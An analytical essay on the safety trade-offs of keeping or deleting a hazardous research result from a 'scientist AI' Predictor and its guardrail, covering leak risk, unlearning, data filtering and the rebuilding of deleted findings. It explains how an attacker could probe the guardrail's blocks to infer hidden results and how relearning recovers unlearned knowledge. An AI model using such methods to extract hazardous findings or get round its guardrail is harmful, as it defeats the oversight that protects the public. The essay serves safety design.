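Good's theorem is about a single decision-maker, and its proof assumes that learning a fact doesn't change how good or bad each act would be in a given state of the world. In Schwarz's counterexample, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you could first read a plot summary that names the novel's villain. The summary is free and relevant, but reading it would make the novel less enjoyable, whoever the villain is. M is dangerous in a similar way. Whether the mechanism works doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but people are much more likely to misuse it if they know that it works.

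Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) gives the example of games where moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. A driver approaching a one-lane bridge can keep going and rely on the oncoming driver to see this and stop. The tactic would be far riskier against a driver who couldn't see the first car.

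If the operators keep R1, thieves could steal it and users could coax it out of the system. The probability that somebody misuses M then depends on the operators' decision, so the evidence is no longer free. The theorem still helps to show R1's value for safety decisions, which is 5 units for each procedure like the one above, but the operators have to subtract the expected harm from a leak.

### What the guardrail needs to know

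In the scientist AI, the guardrail would make the decision about the procedure. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the guardrail could screen the actions of other AI systems, including agents. Under the 2026 definitions, the guardrail is a Predictor, so its estimates of harm depend on its training data.

For simplicity, suppose the guardrail blocks any action with a probability of harm above 0.05, the point at which the procedure's expected harm equals its benefit. With R1 in the data, the estimated probability is 0.67 × 0.15 = 0.10, so the guardrail blocks the procedure. Without R1, the estimate is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so the guardrail allows it.

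A second guardrail wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested using one instance of the system to guard another when the stakes are high, but two instances trained without R1 would both estimate 0.015.

The operators could compensate for the missing result by lowering the threshold. Suppose there is one such procedure for each of the 200 suspect mechanisms, about 20 of which work:

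| Guardrail | Procedures blocked | Blocked although the mechanism doesn't work | Expected accidents | Net value in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test results, threshold 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 700 |
| Without the test results, threshold 0.01 | 200 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| With the test results, threshold 0.05 | 27 | 9 | 0.3 | 835 |

The lower threshold prevents the accidents only by blocking all 200 procedures. The scaffold would also block them all if it queried the probability of each accident on the assumption that the mechanism works, because that probability is always 0.15. With the test results, the guardrail prevents nine tenths of the expected accidents and blocks only 27 procedures.

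Deleting R1 would also make the system look safer than it is. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use the posterior both as the training target and as the standard for measuring the danger of the whole deployment. Deleting R1 would change that standard too, so the procedure's estimated risk would be 1.5 per cent instead of the 10 per cent estimated with R1 included. An audit based on the reduced posterior would miss the difference.

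Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether there is enough data to assess the relevant hazards, and don't cover harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data. Deleting R1 would therefore turn a known hazard into one that the safety argument doesn't cover.

### Whether deletion biases the dataset

The safety argument depends on keeping preferences about outcomes out of the Predictor's training. Bengio and colleagues forbid favouring a Predictor for the consequences of deploying it, whether through the training objective, the updates or the choice among saved versions of the model. A second, more formal requirement is roughly that swapping possible futures should not change how training works, provided those futures share a past and the prior treats them alike. Both rules concern the training process, so operators could delete R1, train on the remaining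 data and still satisfy them.

A separate assumption covers the choice of data by requiring that the prior and the dataset be "purely epistemic inputs" to the posterior. Deleting a result to prevent misuse seems to break this assumption, because the reason for deleting it has nothing to do with whether it is true. This is an inference from the paper's requirements. Bengio and colleagues exclude attacks through data selection from their analysis.

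The concern is more serious if deletion becomes routine. Operators who may keep or delete each of 20 sensitive records choose among 2²⁰ datasets, or just over a million. Suppose they deploy one version, watch what users do with it, delete the records behind the answers they regret, and train again. After enough rounds, they will have used the dataset to select a Predictor for its consequences, which the design forbids the training objective to do. They might have good intentions, but a government could use the same routine to remove results that embarrassed it.

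A fixed, published exclusion rule would avoid most of this. The operators would decide in advance which subjects to exclude and apply the rule regardless of the results, so they couldn't use later deletions to steer the system. They could also record the rule in the dataset, so that the absence of a result on M would not be evidence about how the test came out.

A rule that deleted only positive results wouldn't have this advantage. If the system assigned a probability of 0.5 that the laboratory had run the test, the absence of any record would raise the probability of M from 0.10 to 0.17.

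Some employers follow exclusion rules of this kind. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz discusses an apparent conflict between using all the evidence and following anti-discrimination rules that exclude information such as an applicant's sex. An employer can follow such a rule without believing anything false about the applicant. The rule also covers only one kind of decision, so a doctor treating the same person can still use the information.

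The operators would still be choosing their rule for its consequences, so the dataset would be neutral only in a loose sense. But publishing the rule and applying it to every outcome seems a good enough answer to the charge of steering. Doing so would not improve the guardrail's estimate of the procedure's risk, which would still be 0.015.

### The cost of a leak

A finding in full use is safe only if the model's weights are secure, the staff who can query the full model are trustworthy and the guardrail works. A thief who copies the weights can bypass the guardrail, and better training makes the stolen answers more reliable. If the laboratory had tested all 200 mechanisms, the thief could use the Predictor to pick out the 27 with positive results.

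Bengio and colleagues also warned in 2025 that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. A thief who did this might have an AI that could help exploit the findings as well as reveal them. If the operators deleted R1 after the theft, the thief's copy would be unaffected.

As an invented example, suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody steals the weights and a 1 per cent chance that the guardrail releases the finding to someone who would misuse it. Suppose also that 50 people can query the full model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of passing the finding on. If these risks are independent, together they give a 6.8 per cent chance of a leak each year and about an even chance over ten years. Halving the guardrail's error rate lowers the annual figure only to 6.3 per cent, while cutting access from 50 people to ten lowers it to 3.0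 per cent.

Suppose that, if M works, a leak leads to deliberate misuse one time in five, and that the misuse causes a loss of 10,000 units. With a 0.67 probability that M works, the average loss from a leak is about 1,330 units, so a 6.8 per cent annual chance of a leak gives an expected loss of about 90 units a year. Keeping R1 prevents a loss of 5 units each time the guardrail blocks a procedure like the one above. The guardrail would need to block about 18 such procedures a year for the benefit of keeping R1 to match the risk, or about eight if only ten people had access.

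They might well see that many if the mechanism often came up in ordinary laboratory work. If hardly anyone would set it off by accident, keeping R1 for the guardrail's sake makes little sense. The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as helping researchers who work on defences.

### One model for the guardrail and another for users

The operators could reduce the risk by training two Predictors. The guardrail would use one trained on all the data, and users would query one trained without the hazardous results. A user who asked about M would get 0.10, while the guardrail would still block the procedure. Employees who needed only ordinary answers wouldn't need access to the full Predictor.

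As with a compartment, the guardrail's decisions could leak what the full model had learned. An attacker who knew the threshold could submit the procedure to see whether the guardrail blocked it. The estimate of harm would be 0.10 after a positive test and 0.0017 after a negative one, so a block would reveal R1.

Blocks for unrelated reasons would partly hide the result, as unrelated refusals do, but an attacker could avoid them by choosing a procedure that was harmless in every other respect. A guardrail that screened only the actions of registered laboratories would be harder to probe, because the operators could trace each attempt.

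The scaffold needs two estimates of harm for each answer, so the guardrail's full Predictor would handle roughly twice as many requests as the users' Predictor. The operators therefore couldn't keep the full Predictor offline until an emergency.

They could have the reduced Predictor screen everything first and send only doubtful cases to the full one. If the cutoff were an estimated risk of 0.01, it would send on all 200 procedures in the example, and the full Predictor would block 27. Sending a case on would reveal nothing about the test results, because the reduced Predictor never learned them. But the reduced Predictor wouldn't send on a procedure if it gave the mechanism a probability below about 0.07, so the full Predictor couldn't catch the most surprising hazards.

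A system with two Predictors would also need its own safety argument. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to future work.

If the operators reserved R2 for the guardrail, users would still see the therapy at 0.28, just as they would if R2 were in a compartment.

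## Whether trained models can be made to forget

Operators who make full use of a result may later regret it, perhaps after somebody tries to steal the weights. Dividing R1 out of the exact posterior would return M from 0.67 to 0.10, but the engineers will have only theories sampled from the posterior or a neural network that approximates it, and removing a result from either is harder.

### Removing a result from a set of samples

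Suppose the system stores 1,000 theories drawn from the posterior after R1. M works in about 667 of them and doesn't work in the other 333. To remove R1, the engineers weight each theory by one over the probability that it gave to R1. Theories in which M works get a weight of 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11, and the rest get 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted share in which M works is then 0.10, the same as with exact division. It is a less precise figure, though, because a third of the samples now carry nine tenths of the weight. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For weights w, it is

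ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Once the engineers have removed R1, their 1,000 samples are worth about 410.

Suppose the test had been better, giving a positive result only 0.1 per cent of the time when M is false. A positive result would have raised the probability of M to 0.99, leaving about ten samples in which M doesn't work. Each of those would get a weight of 1,000, and the whole set would be only as informative as about 12 equally weighted samples. The restored probability would therefore depend heavily on luck in the original draw. With seven such samples instead of ten, it would be 0.14, and with 13 it would be 0.08.

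For a large number of samples N, Bayes' rule turns the formula into

ESS ≈ N / (P(R) × A)

where P(R) is the overall probability of the result and A is the average of 1/P(R | T) over all theories T, weighted by their probabilities before the result. For R1, A is 0.10/0.90 + 0.90/0.05 ≈ 18.1, and 1,000 / (0.135 × 18.1) ≈ 410. A becomes very large when a theory that seemed likely beforehand gave the result almost no chance of happening. The results that taught the system most are therefore the hardest to remove, and a result that makes a doubtful mechanism nearly certain is one of them.

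Drawing more samples helps up to a point. For an effective sample size of 1,000 after removing R1, the engineers would need about 2,400 samples, or about 82,000 with the better test. But if the test's false-positive rate were 0.00001, about nine in ten sets of 1,000 would contain only theories that include M. In those sets, all the weights would be equal, so the effective sample size would be 1,000 even though the reweighting had changed nothing and M's probability was still 1.

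When the unknown is a continuous number, reweighting can fail completely. In the earlier line-fitting model, the precision of the slope estimate starts at 1 and reaches 6 after five points at x = 1. If the prior is centred on zero and all five points have y = 0, then after one point is removed, 1,000 reweighted samples are worth about 980 unweighted ones. After two are removed, they are worth about 870. Removing three makes the average squared weight infinite, so no number of samples is sure to be enough. In this model, that happens whenever the erased points supplied at least half of the precision.

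### Adjusting the posterior without retraining

Instead of reweighting old samples, engineers can fit a new approximate posterior. The method of Nguyen and colleagues uses variational inference, which picks the best approximation q from a family of simpler distributions. They judge closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero when the two are the same. To remove the data D_e from the full dataset D, they minimise

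U(q) = E_q[log P(D_e | T)] + KL(q ‖ P(T | D))

The first term falls as q shifts towards theories that gave the erased data a low probability. The second term rises as q moves away from the old posterior. For R1, U is −1.07 if M stays at 0.67, reaches its minimum of −2.00 when M is 0.10, and rises to −1.93 when M is 0.01. Without the second term, U would reach its minimum when M is zero, and the system would rule out a mechanism that it should only consider unlikely.

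This works exactly if the old posterior is exact. When it is only approximate, Nguyen and colleagues use an "adjusted likelihood", which removes the evidence only from theories whose probability is more than λ times the highest and leaves the rest unchanged. At λ = 0 it removes the evidence from every theory, and at λ = 1 it changes nothing. The choice of λ matters a great deal when a result is decisive. After the better test, the theories without M have about 1 per cent as much probability as those with it, so a λ of 0.05 would leave M at 0.99.

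The other remedy measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The fitting then averages over samples from the old posterior, weighting each sample by one over the likelihood. These are the same weights as before, so the method presumably has the same trouble with decisive results, although it was much steadier than the first remedy in the paper's experiments.

The largest experiment erased 100,000 flights from a dataset of about two million. The original posterior had a KL divergence of 4,344 from one retrained on the remaining flights. With no threshold, the first method reduced this to 2,630 and the reversed one to 455. A well-chosen threshold λ reduced these further, to 1,943 and 367.

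In some of the other experiments, the erased data had made little difference to the model. Nguyen and colleagues erased 412 of 1,372 banknotes at random from a model that detects forgeries, but the original model and the one retrained without them gave almost identical predictions. When 10,000 of 60,000 clothing images were erased, the unlearned model agreed with the retrained one on 99.34 per cent of test images and with the original on 99.22 per cent, a difference of 12 images in 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues expect erased data to be largely redundant in practice. That is reasonable for one customer's records, but R1 is not redundant, because it is the only test of M.

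Rawat and colleagues tested a case where the erased data mattered. They trained a small neural network on 300 points along a noisy wave, then tried to make it forget the 200 in the middle. They used two methods, including Nguyen and colleagues'. Both were highly sensitive to their settings, and one setting produced a posterior that did not resemble the retrained one. They also warn that errors can build up when engineers use the variational method repeatedly.

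Fu, He and Tao (2022), in *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference*, worked with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples by a random walk that spends more time where the posterior is higher. They estimate how far the erased data had pulled the posterior and move every sample back by that amount. They say that an algorithm performs "ε-knowledge removal" if

KL(posterior after unlearning ‖ posterior after retraining) ≤ ε

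and prove that theirs does so for an ε close to the best that any such shift could achieve. But the definition doesn't require ε to be small, and a shift can't change the shape of a distribution. Removing all five points from the line-fitting model, for example, should widen the spread of the slope from 0.41 to 1, and moving the samples sideways leaves it at 0.41. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can't recover the retrained posterior exactly.

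They tested it on a small image classifier by removing pictures from one class, first 3,000 and then all 5,000. One measure was the success rate of a membership test, which guesses whether a particular image was in the training data.

| Experiment and measure | Before removal | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, KL divergence on flights, first method, no threshold | 4,344 | 2,630 | 0 |
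| Nguyen and colleagues, the same, reversed KL | 4,344 | 455 | 0 |
| Fu and colleagues, error on 3,000 removed images | 18.9% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, error on 5,000 removed images | 19.1% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Fu and colleagues, membership test on 3,000 removed images | 80.1% | 69.2% | 51.9% |

The model's error rate on the 3,000 images moved 44 per cent of the way to a retrained model's, so an operator who saw only error rates would think the removal had half worked. The estimated ε, which is the quantity in the guarantee, moved about 0.2 per cent of the way.

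### Leaving the finding out of the training data

The scientist AI's Predictor would be far larger than any of these models, and the closest evidence comes from language models. Researchers have had much more success keeping hazardous knowledge out of them than removing it later.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to about 8 per cent of the main training text. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

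O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2024. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge that tends to go along with dangerous expertise. A model can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random. The team therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

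The filtered models also resisted learning the hazardous subject through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on it, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not change their scores. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

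The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, and they answered very well when a passage containing the answer came with the question. A scientist AI should behave the same way. If R1 were missing from its training data but a user included the record in a query's context, an accurate Predictor would return 0.67. Leaving R1 out of the training data therefore gives no protection against people who already have it.

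The same ability gives operators a simple way to keep a result available. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of hazardous knowledge only for trusted users. The operators of a scientist AI could similarly leave R1 out of every training run, lock the record away, and add it to the context when vetted researchers need it. For a single result, this seems easier than training a compartment into the model, and it would leave no compartment for a thief to copy. The method would work less well for a large body of results, which wouldn't fit into a query.

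O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this protected them no better than ignorance and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject. Forged records would damage a scientist AI's honesty even if they worked, and this result is some evidence that they wouldn't work.

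A document on a harmless subject may contain one hazardous sentence. For this reason, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents dropped instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Token filtering also did less harm to the models' performance in biology, the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

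The model filtered to be ignorant of medicine learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, though the researchers had worried that it couldn't learn this. That suggests operators can combine filtering with abstention.

A model can learn from small traces in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from phrases scattered through them. Labelling such data is difficult, which Shilov and colleagues give as a reason to isolate knowledge during training instead of filtering the data beforehand. For R1, the operators would have only a handful of records to label, and could do it by hand once they had found them all.

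### Unlearning after training

Filtering can't remove a result that a Predictor has already learned. Unlearning is meant to remove it by changing the trained model, usually through further training with a different objective. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the model's error on the text it should forget. Another method, published with the WMDP benchmark, pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards random noise.

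Neither objective includes a stopping value such as 0.10. Gradient ascent is like minimising U without its second term, so engineers have to restrain it by also training on text that the model should retain. They could lower M's probability this way, but they would need a retrained Predictor to determine when it was low enough.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested both methods and a third that trains the model on wrong answers. It mainly used an 8-billion-parameter model, with questions about the dates of historical events, general knowledge and material from WMDP. The first two methods lowered the model's scores sharply. But at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on the lost subject came back under testing in every case where the model had learned the facts in its original training and unlearning had left its other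 abilities largely intact. Because the accuracy came back, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The 88 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because guessing alone scores about 25 per cent on four-option questions. If the original accuracy was 70 per cent, recovering 88 per cent of it means scoring about 62 per cent, while guessing would recover 36 per cent of it. Still, 62 is much closer to the original 70 than to the 25 expected from guessing.

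Later work describes the same problem. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning methods typically mask capabilities and leave the underlying patterns in the network largely untouched. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports an earlier finding that unlearning is about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, since both mostly obscure the model's knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more robust method but calls current methods' lack of robustness a critical issue, citing Deeb and Roger's 88 per cent figure as evidence.

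Part of the trouble is how researchers have measured success. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates 13 unlearning methods in AI agents, points out that researchers using methods that change a model's weights assume its answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is answering. These do less damage to general ability but may hide the knowledge without removing it, so for a scientist AI they belong with the restrictions on queries.

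Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), for instance, uses WMDP and models of seven and eight billion parameters. Nearly all of the evidence also concerns whole subjects or facts that appeared many times in a model's original training data. R1 is one result in four or five records, and it might be easier to remove. Barez and colleagues consider specific, identifiable data the most promising target for unlearning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts in a later round of training, as an existing Predictor would have if engineers had updated it with R1.

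However, a language model can learn a date without changing its other answers, whereas learning R1 also changes the Predictor's answers about B and everything else that depends on M. Engineers would have to reverse all of those changes.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that it should leave intact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes models that give worse answers to harmless questions because these contain words from the forgotten material. In a scientist AI, bad answers clustered around M would reveal that somebody had removed something there. Barez and colleagues add that each removal tends to reduce general performance somewhat, and that the next one starts from the weakened model. In their main results, Deeb and Roger allowed a loss of up to 5 per cent of the accuracy on other questions. If each removal loses the full 5 per cent, ten in a row would leave about 60 per cent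 of the original accuracy.

### What retraining would cost

Retraining without R1 avoids these side effects, but it requires repeating all the training to leave out a few pages. O'Brien and colleagues' models each read 550 billion tokens. If an unlearning run read ten million tokens (an invented figure), it would need roughly 1/55,000 as much computing. For this reason, Deeb and Roger call it impractical to filter the data and repeat the original training.

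That comparison is less discouraging for a scientist AI, because its developers would be training new Predictors on larger datasets anyway. If each run starts from scratch, leaving R1 out of the next one takes almost no extra work beyond finding its records. The main drawback is the delay. With one full run a year, a finding stays in the weights for another six months on average if the operators decide to remove it at a random time.

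They can shorten that by keeping the last Predictor trained before R1 arrived. Putting it back into service takes R1 out of use the same day, but loses everything else the system has learned since. Or they can keep the current Predictor running and have the scaffold block questions in M's class until the new one is ready. They can also arrange the training so that less of it needs repeating. Fu and colleagues mention SISA, a framework that retrains only the part of a model that the deleted data affected.

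A single retraining can also handle any number of deletions, while each unlearning run damages the model further. Unlearning makes most sense as a stopgap, when a finding is already in a Predictor that the operators can't take out of service. Even then, it gives little protection against a thief, who will have the weights and plenty of time to recover the finding.

### What would certify success

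*Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual standard, which is that the unlearned model should match one retrained without the erased data. Checking this directly for R1 would mean retraining the Predictor without R1, and operators who had done that could simply use that model. They can instead test the unlearning method on a dozen harmless results, comparing each unlearned model with one retrained without that result, before trusting the method with R1. The harmless results should be as decisive as R1, or the test will be too easy.

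The match can't be perfect, because training involves chance and two retrained models will differ, so the unlearned model only has to fall within that variation. When Fu and colleagues repeated their retraining, the error on the 3,000 removed images varied by about one percentage point around 46.7 per cent, so their unlearned model, at 31.1 per cent, clearly fails. For a scientist AI, the comparison should include B and other consequences of M, since a model could return 0.10 for M and still reveal it through its answers about those consequences.

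Deeb and Roger propose a stricter definition that needs no retrained model. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about the other. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should not be predictably different in a world where the answer was the other year.

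For R1, engineers could test this by training some Predictors on the real record and others on a copy that says the test was negative. They would then make all of them unlearn the record and ask an auditor to tell the two groups apart. An auditor who does no better than chance has found no trace of R1. But the engineers would need about 150 Predictors to distinguish an auditor who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is guessing, so the test is practical only for small models. A better auditor might also succeed where the first one failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own attacks, which give only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

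Retraining is much easier to certify, because auditors can check the training data instead of the weights. They need a complete list of the records that went into the run, proof that the run used that list and started from fresh weights, and a search for anything that mentions the test of M. The search is the weak point, because if it missed one message from the laboratory reporting a positive result, the new Predictor could learn from that message alone to put M at 0.41.

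## Whether a deleted finding can be rebuilt from what remains

Suppose the search finds every message about R1, and the engineers train a new Predictor without them. The removal is then exact, but M returns to 0.10 only if nothing else in the dataset is relevant to M.

R1 and R2 were the positive tests of M and K. Let R3 be a routine result in M's field that nobody saw any reason to restrict. R3 is six times as probable if M works as if M doesn't, and it is independent of R1 once we know whether M works.

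| Results in the dataset | Odds on M | M works |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| R3 only | 2 : 3 | 0.40 |
| R1 only | 2 : 1 | 0.67 |
| R1 and R3 | 12 : 1 | 0.92 |

Deleting R1 lowers the probability of M from 0.92 to 0.40, which is still four times the laboratory's starting figure. The deletion also raises the information that another run of the test of M would yield, from about 0.19 bits to about 0.61. An information-seeking generator will therefore soon propose repeating the experiment that produced R1, so the operators have to block that test as well.

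The operators could also delete R3, but then everyone who uses it for something else would lose it. Deletion is harder when the evidence is spread across many weak results. Six results that each multiply the odds by 1.35 together have about the same effect as R3. To keep M at or below 0.15, the operators would have to delete five of the six, and a person labelling hazardous records would probably have labelled none of them hazardous.

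### Putting scattered evidence together

A posterior combines weak evidence by definition, but a neural network might not. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do this in *Connecting the Dots*. They worried that a developer could remove a dangerous fact from the training data but leave hints of it scattered across other documents.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five cities code names and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of the distance and direction from each coded city to known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some noise. Each coded city had 5,045 statements, none of which named it. When asked which city a code name stood for, the trained models gave the right answer 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice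 between a typical local food and foods from neighbouring countries, they put 57 per cent of the probability on the local one.

Another experiment is closer to the six weak results. Models were trained on single coin flips and had to learn how biased the coin was. A head is only about 1.14 times as probable from a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time as from one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the more biased coin gave a higher probability to the higher bias. The difference was consistent enough for the researchers to identify which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

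GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after training when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt and did not let it write out its reasoning. The models therefore probably made the inference during training, which leaves no written reasoning for an auditor to read.

Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it in cases that mattered for safety. They had built datasets in which thousands of documents pointed to one hidden fact, and ordinary training data are much messier. Their judgement was reasonable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those models are now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and Meta's Llama 3 gave similar results on the one task they tried with it.

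According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models only to make choices that fitted a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, and some of these models could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later.

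However, the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text scored no better than chance on the harder version of the hazardous biology questions, so they evidently hadn't rebuilt the subject from the rest of their training text.

Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences, is a larger case of the same kind. It was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. *ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark of viral genomics, reports match scores between 24.9 and 27.3 for viral sequences generated by eight versions of Evo and Evo 2. If the score is the percentage of letters that match, guessing among the four letters would score about 25. So Evo 2 generates viral sequences poorly, which is consistent with the exclusion having worked. But this is weak evidence,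 because reproducing a sequence letter by letter is hard anyway, and the original Evo did almost as well.

A model can also recognise features of a sequence that it can't write. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore sets wider tests for the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. They measure how well the model predicts the excluded sequences, mutation effects and virulence, each before and after further training. Excluding the sequences could stop the model from predicting them well but still leave it able to predict mutation effects or virulence.

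*Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) tested whether Evo 2 had learned how DNA folds inside the cell, and found that it couldn't distinguish the sequences that organise the folding from matched random ones. Nobody had withheld this from Evo 2, so a large model can evidently fail to learn much of what its data imply. That is little reassurance for operators, because a better model might learn how DNA folds from the same data.

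A scientist AI is also meant to be good at rebuilding a missing finding from the records that remain. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories that dominate the posterior to contain hidden facts that each account for many records, since one such fact explains the data more compactly than separate explanations would. They list measurements, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and claims from different authors among the records that can identify such a fact. The Explainer is designed to propose these hidden facts. GPT-3.5 could name the city 56 per cent of the time, though nobody designed it to. If a scientist AI failed to reach 0.40 for M from R3, its designers would count that as an error and try to fix it.

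### Findings that follow from retained theories

Some findings need no further evidence, because they follow from what the system already has. Bengio and colleagues call a variable v deducible from an event E if

P_0(E) > 0 and P_0(v = 1 | E) is either 0 or 1

E fully determines v. If the retained data establish that M works, the posterior probability that M works is 1 with or without R1, so deleting R1 does not change it.

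This question matters most for results that come from computers. The 2026 design treats the output of a program as a factual observation. But the output of a deterministic program follows from its code and input, so if the system has both, deleting the output doesn't change the posterior. The deletion may still change the Predictor, which has limited computing power. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that the Predictor can recognise everything deducible, but they expect it to get closer to the posterior with more computation, and the Explainer can add some of that computation while answering a query. Deleting a calculated result therefore protects it from being rebuilt only while the calculation requires a lot of computing power.

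A deleted finding may take little effort to rebuild. For a Swiss conference on weapons control in 2021, the drug discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined how somebody could misuse its molecule generator, MegaSyn. MegaSyn normally avoids toxic molecules. When the company had it look for them instead, it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons that were not in its training data. The company made none of the molecules and didn't check whether anyone could. Its scientists remarked that they could easily erase the molecules, but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. If they erased the list, somebody with the same software and data could rebuild it in about six hours.

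With facts in ordinary language, the deductions are shorter and easier to study. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that must forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who gets both facts out of it can work out the third. They say that a model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

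k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is everything the model knew, U is what it has forgotten, R is a set of logical rules, and Ω is the deductive closure, meaning everything that the remaining facts and the rules imply.

To remove the fact about Wyatt, it is enough to also remove either of the two supporting facts. Usually there are many more options. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. For more than half of the facts they examined, their search found between six and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove, each of which would be insufficient if any fact were left out. Finding the set that best matches what a method has removed can be computationally intractable, so they used an approximation.

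They then tried four unlearning methods on four language models, using each method to remove a single relationship. The methods could remove the stated fact without much damage, but when they also had to remove supporting facts, they either left enough to deduce the target or erased more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. The methods worked better on the larger models, which may mean that a model is easier to edit when it better represents how facts connect.

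*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target fact to the premises that support it, then selects which to cut. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a benchmark built on six kinds of inference, from the simplest (p implies q, and p, therefore q) to chains of several steps. One of the six covers facts that remain under another name.

Keeping a deleted fact from being rebuilt is easier for a family tree than for M. The rules about fathers and husbands are certain, and there are only 48. The premises behind a scientific finding may include well-known chemistry that thousands of other answers depend on, and the operators can't block a line of reasoning that nobody has thought of yet. If M follows from R3 and textbook facts, they can realistically delete only R3.

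### Records that the result left behind

R1 also influenced what people did next. Suppose the laboratory orders a follow-up study 80 per cent of the time after a positive test of M and 10 per cent of the time after a negative one. The operators delete R1 and the study's findings but overlook the order form, which contains no data. The laboratory would order a follow-up with probability 0.73 if M works and 0.135 if it doesn't, so the form has a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. A Predictor that had learned how the laboratory chooses its studies would raise the probability that M works from 0.40 to 0.78.

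A saved answer is worse. If a user's file records that the old Predictor gave M a probability of 0.92, anyone who knows that R3 supports only 0.40 can recover R1's likelihood ratio of 18. A user with access to both the open and sealed versions could recover R2's in the same way. An explanation trace that includes the old probability would allow the same calculation as the saved answer.

The 2026 design allows both inferences. It treats each answer a deployed Predictor has given as a set of statements about the world, with the same status as any other fact. Bengio and colleagues rule out theories in which the current Predictor's answers caused the data it is learning from, but an earlier Predictor's answers may have caused later data. The next Predictor can therefore evaluate the hypothesis that the laboratory ordered a study because the previous Predictor had rated M highly.

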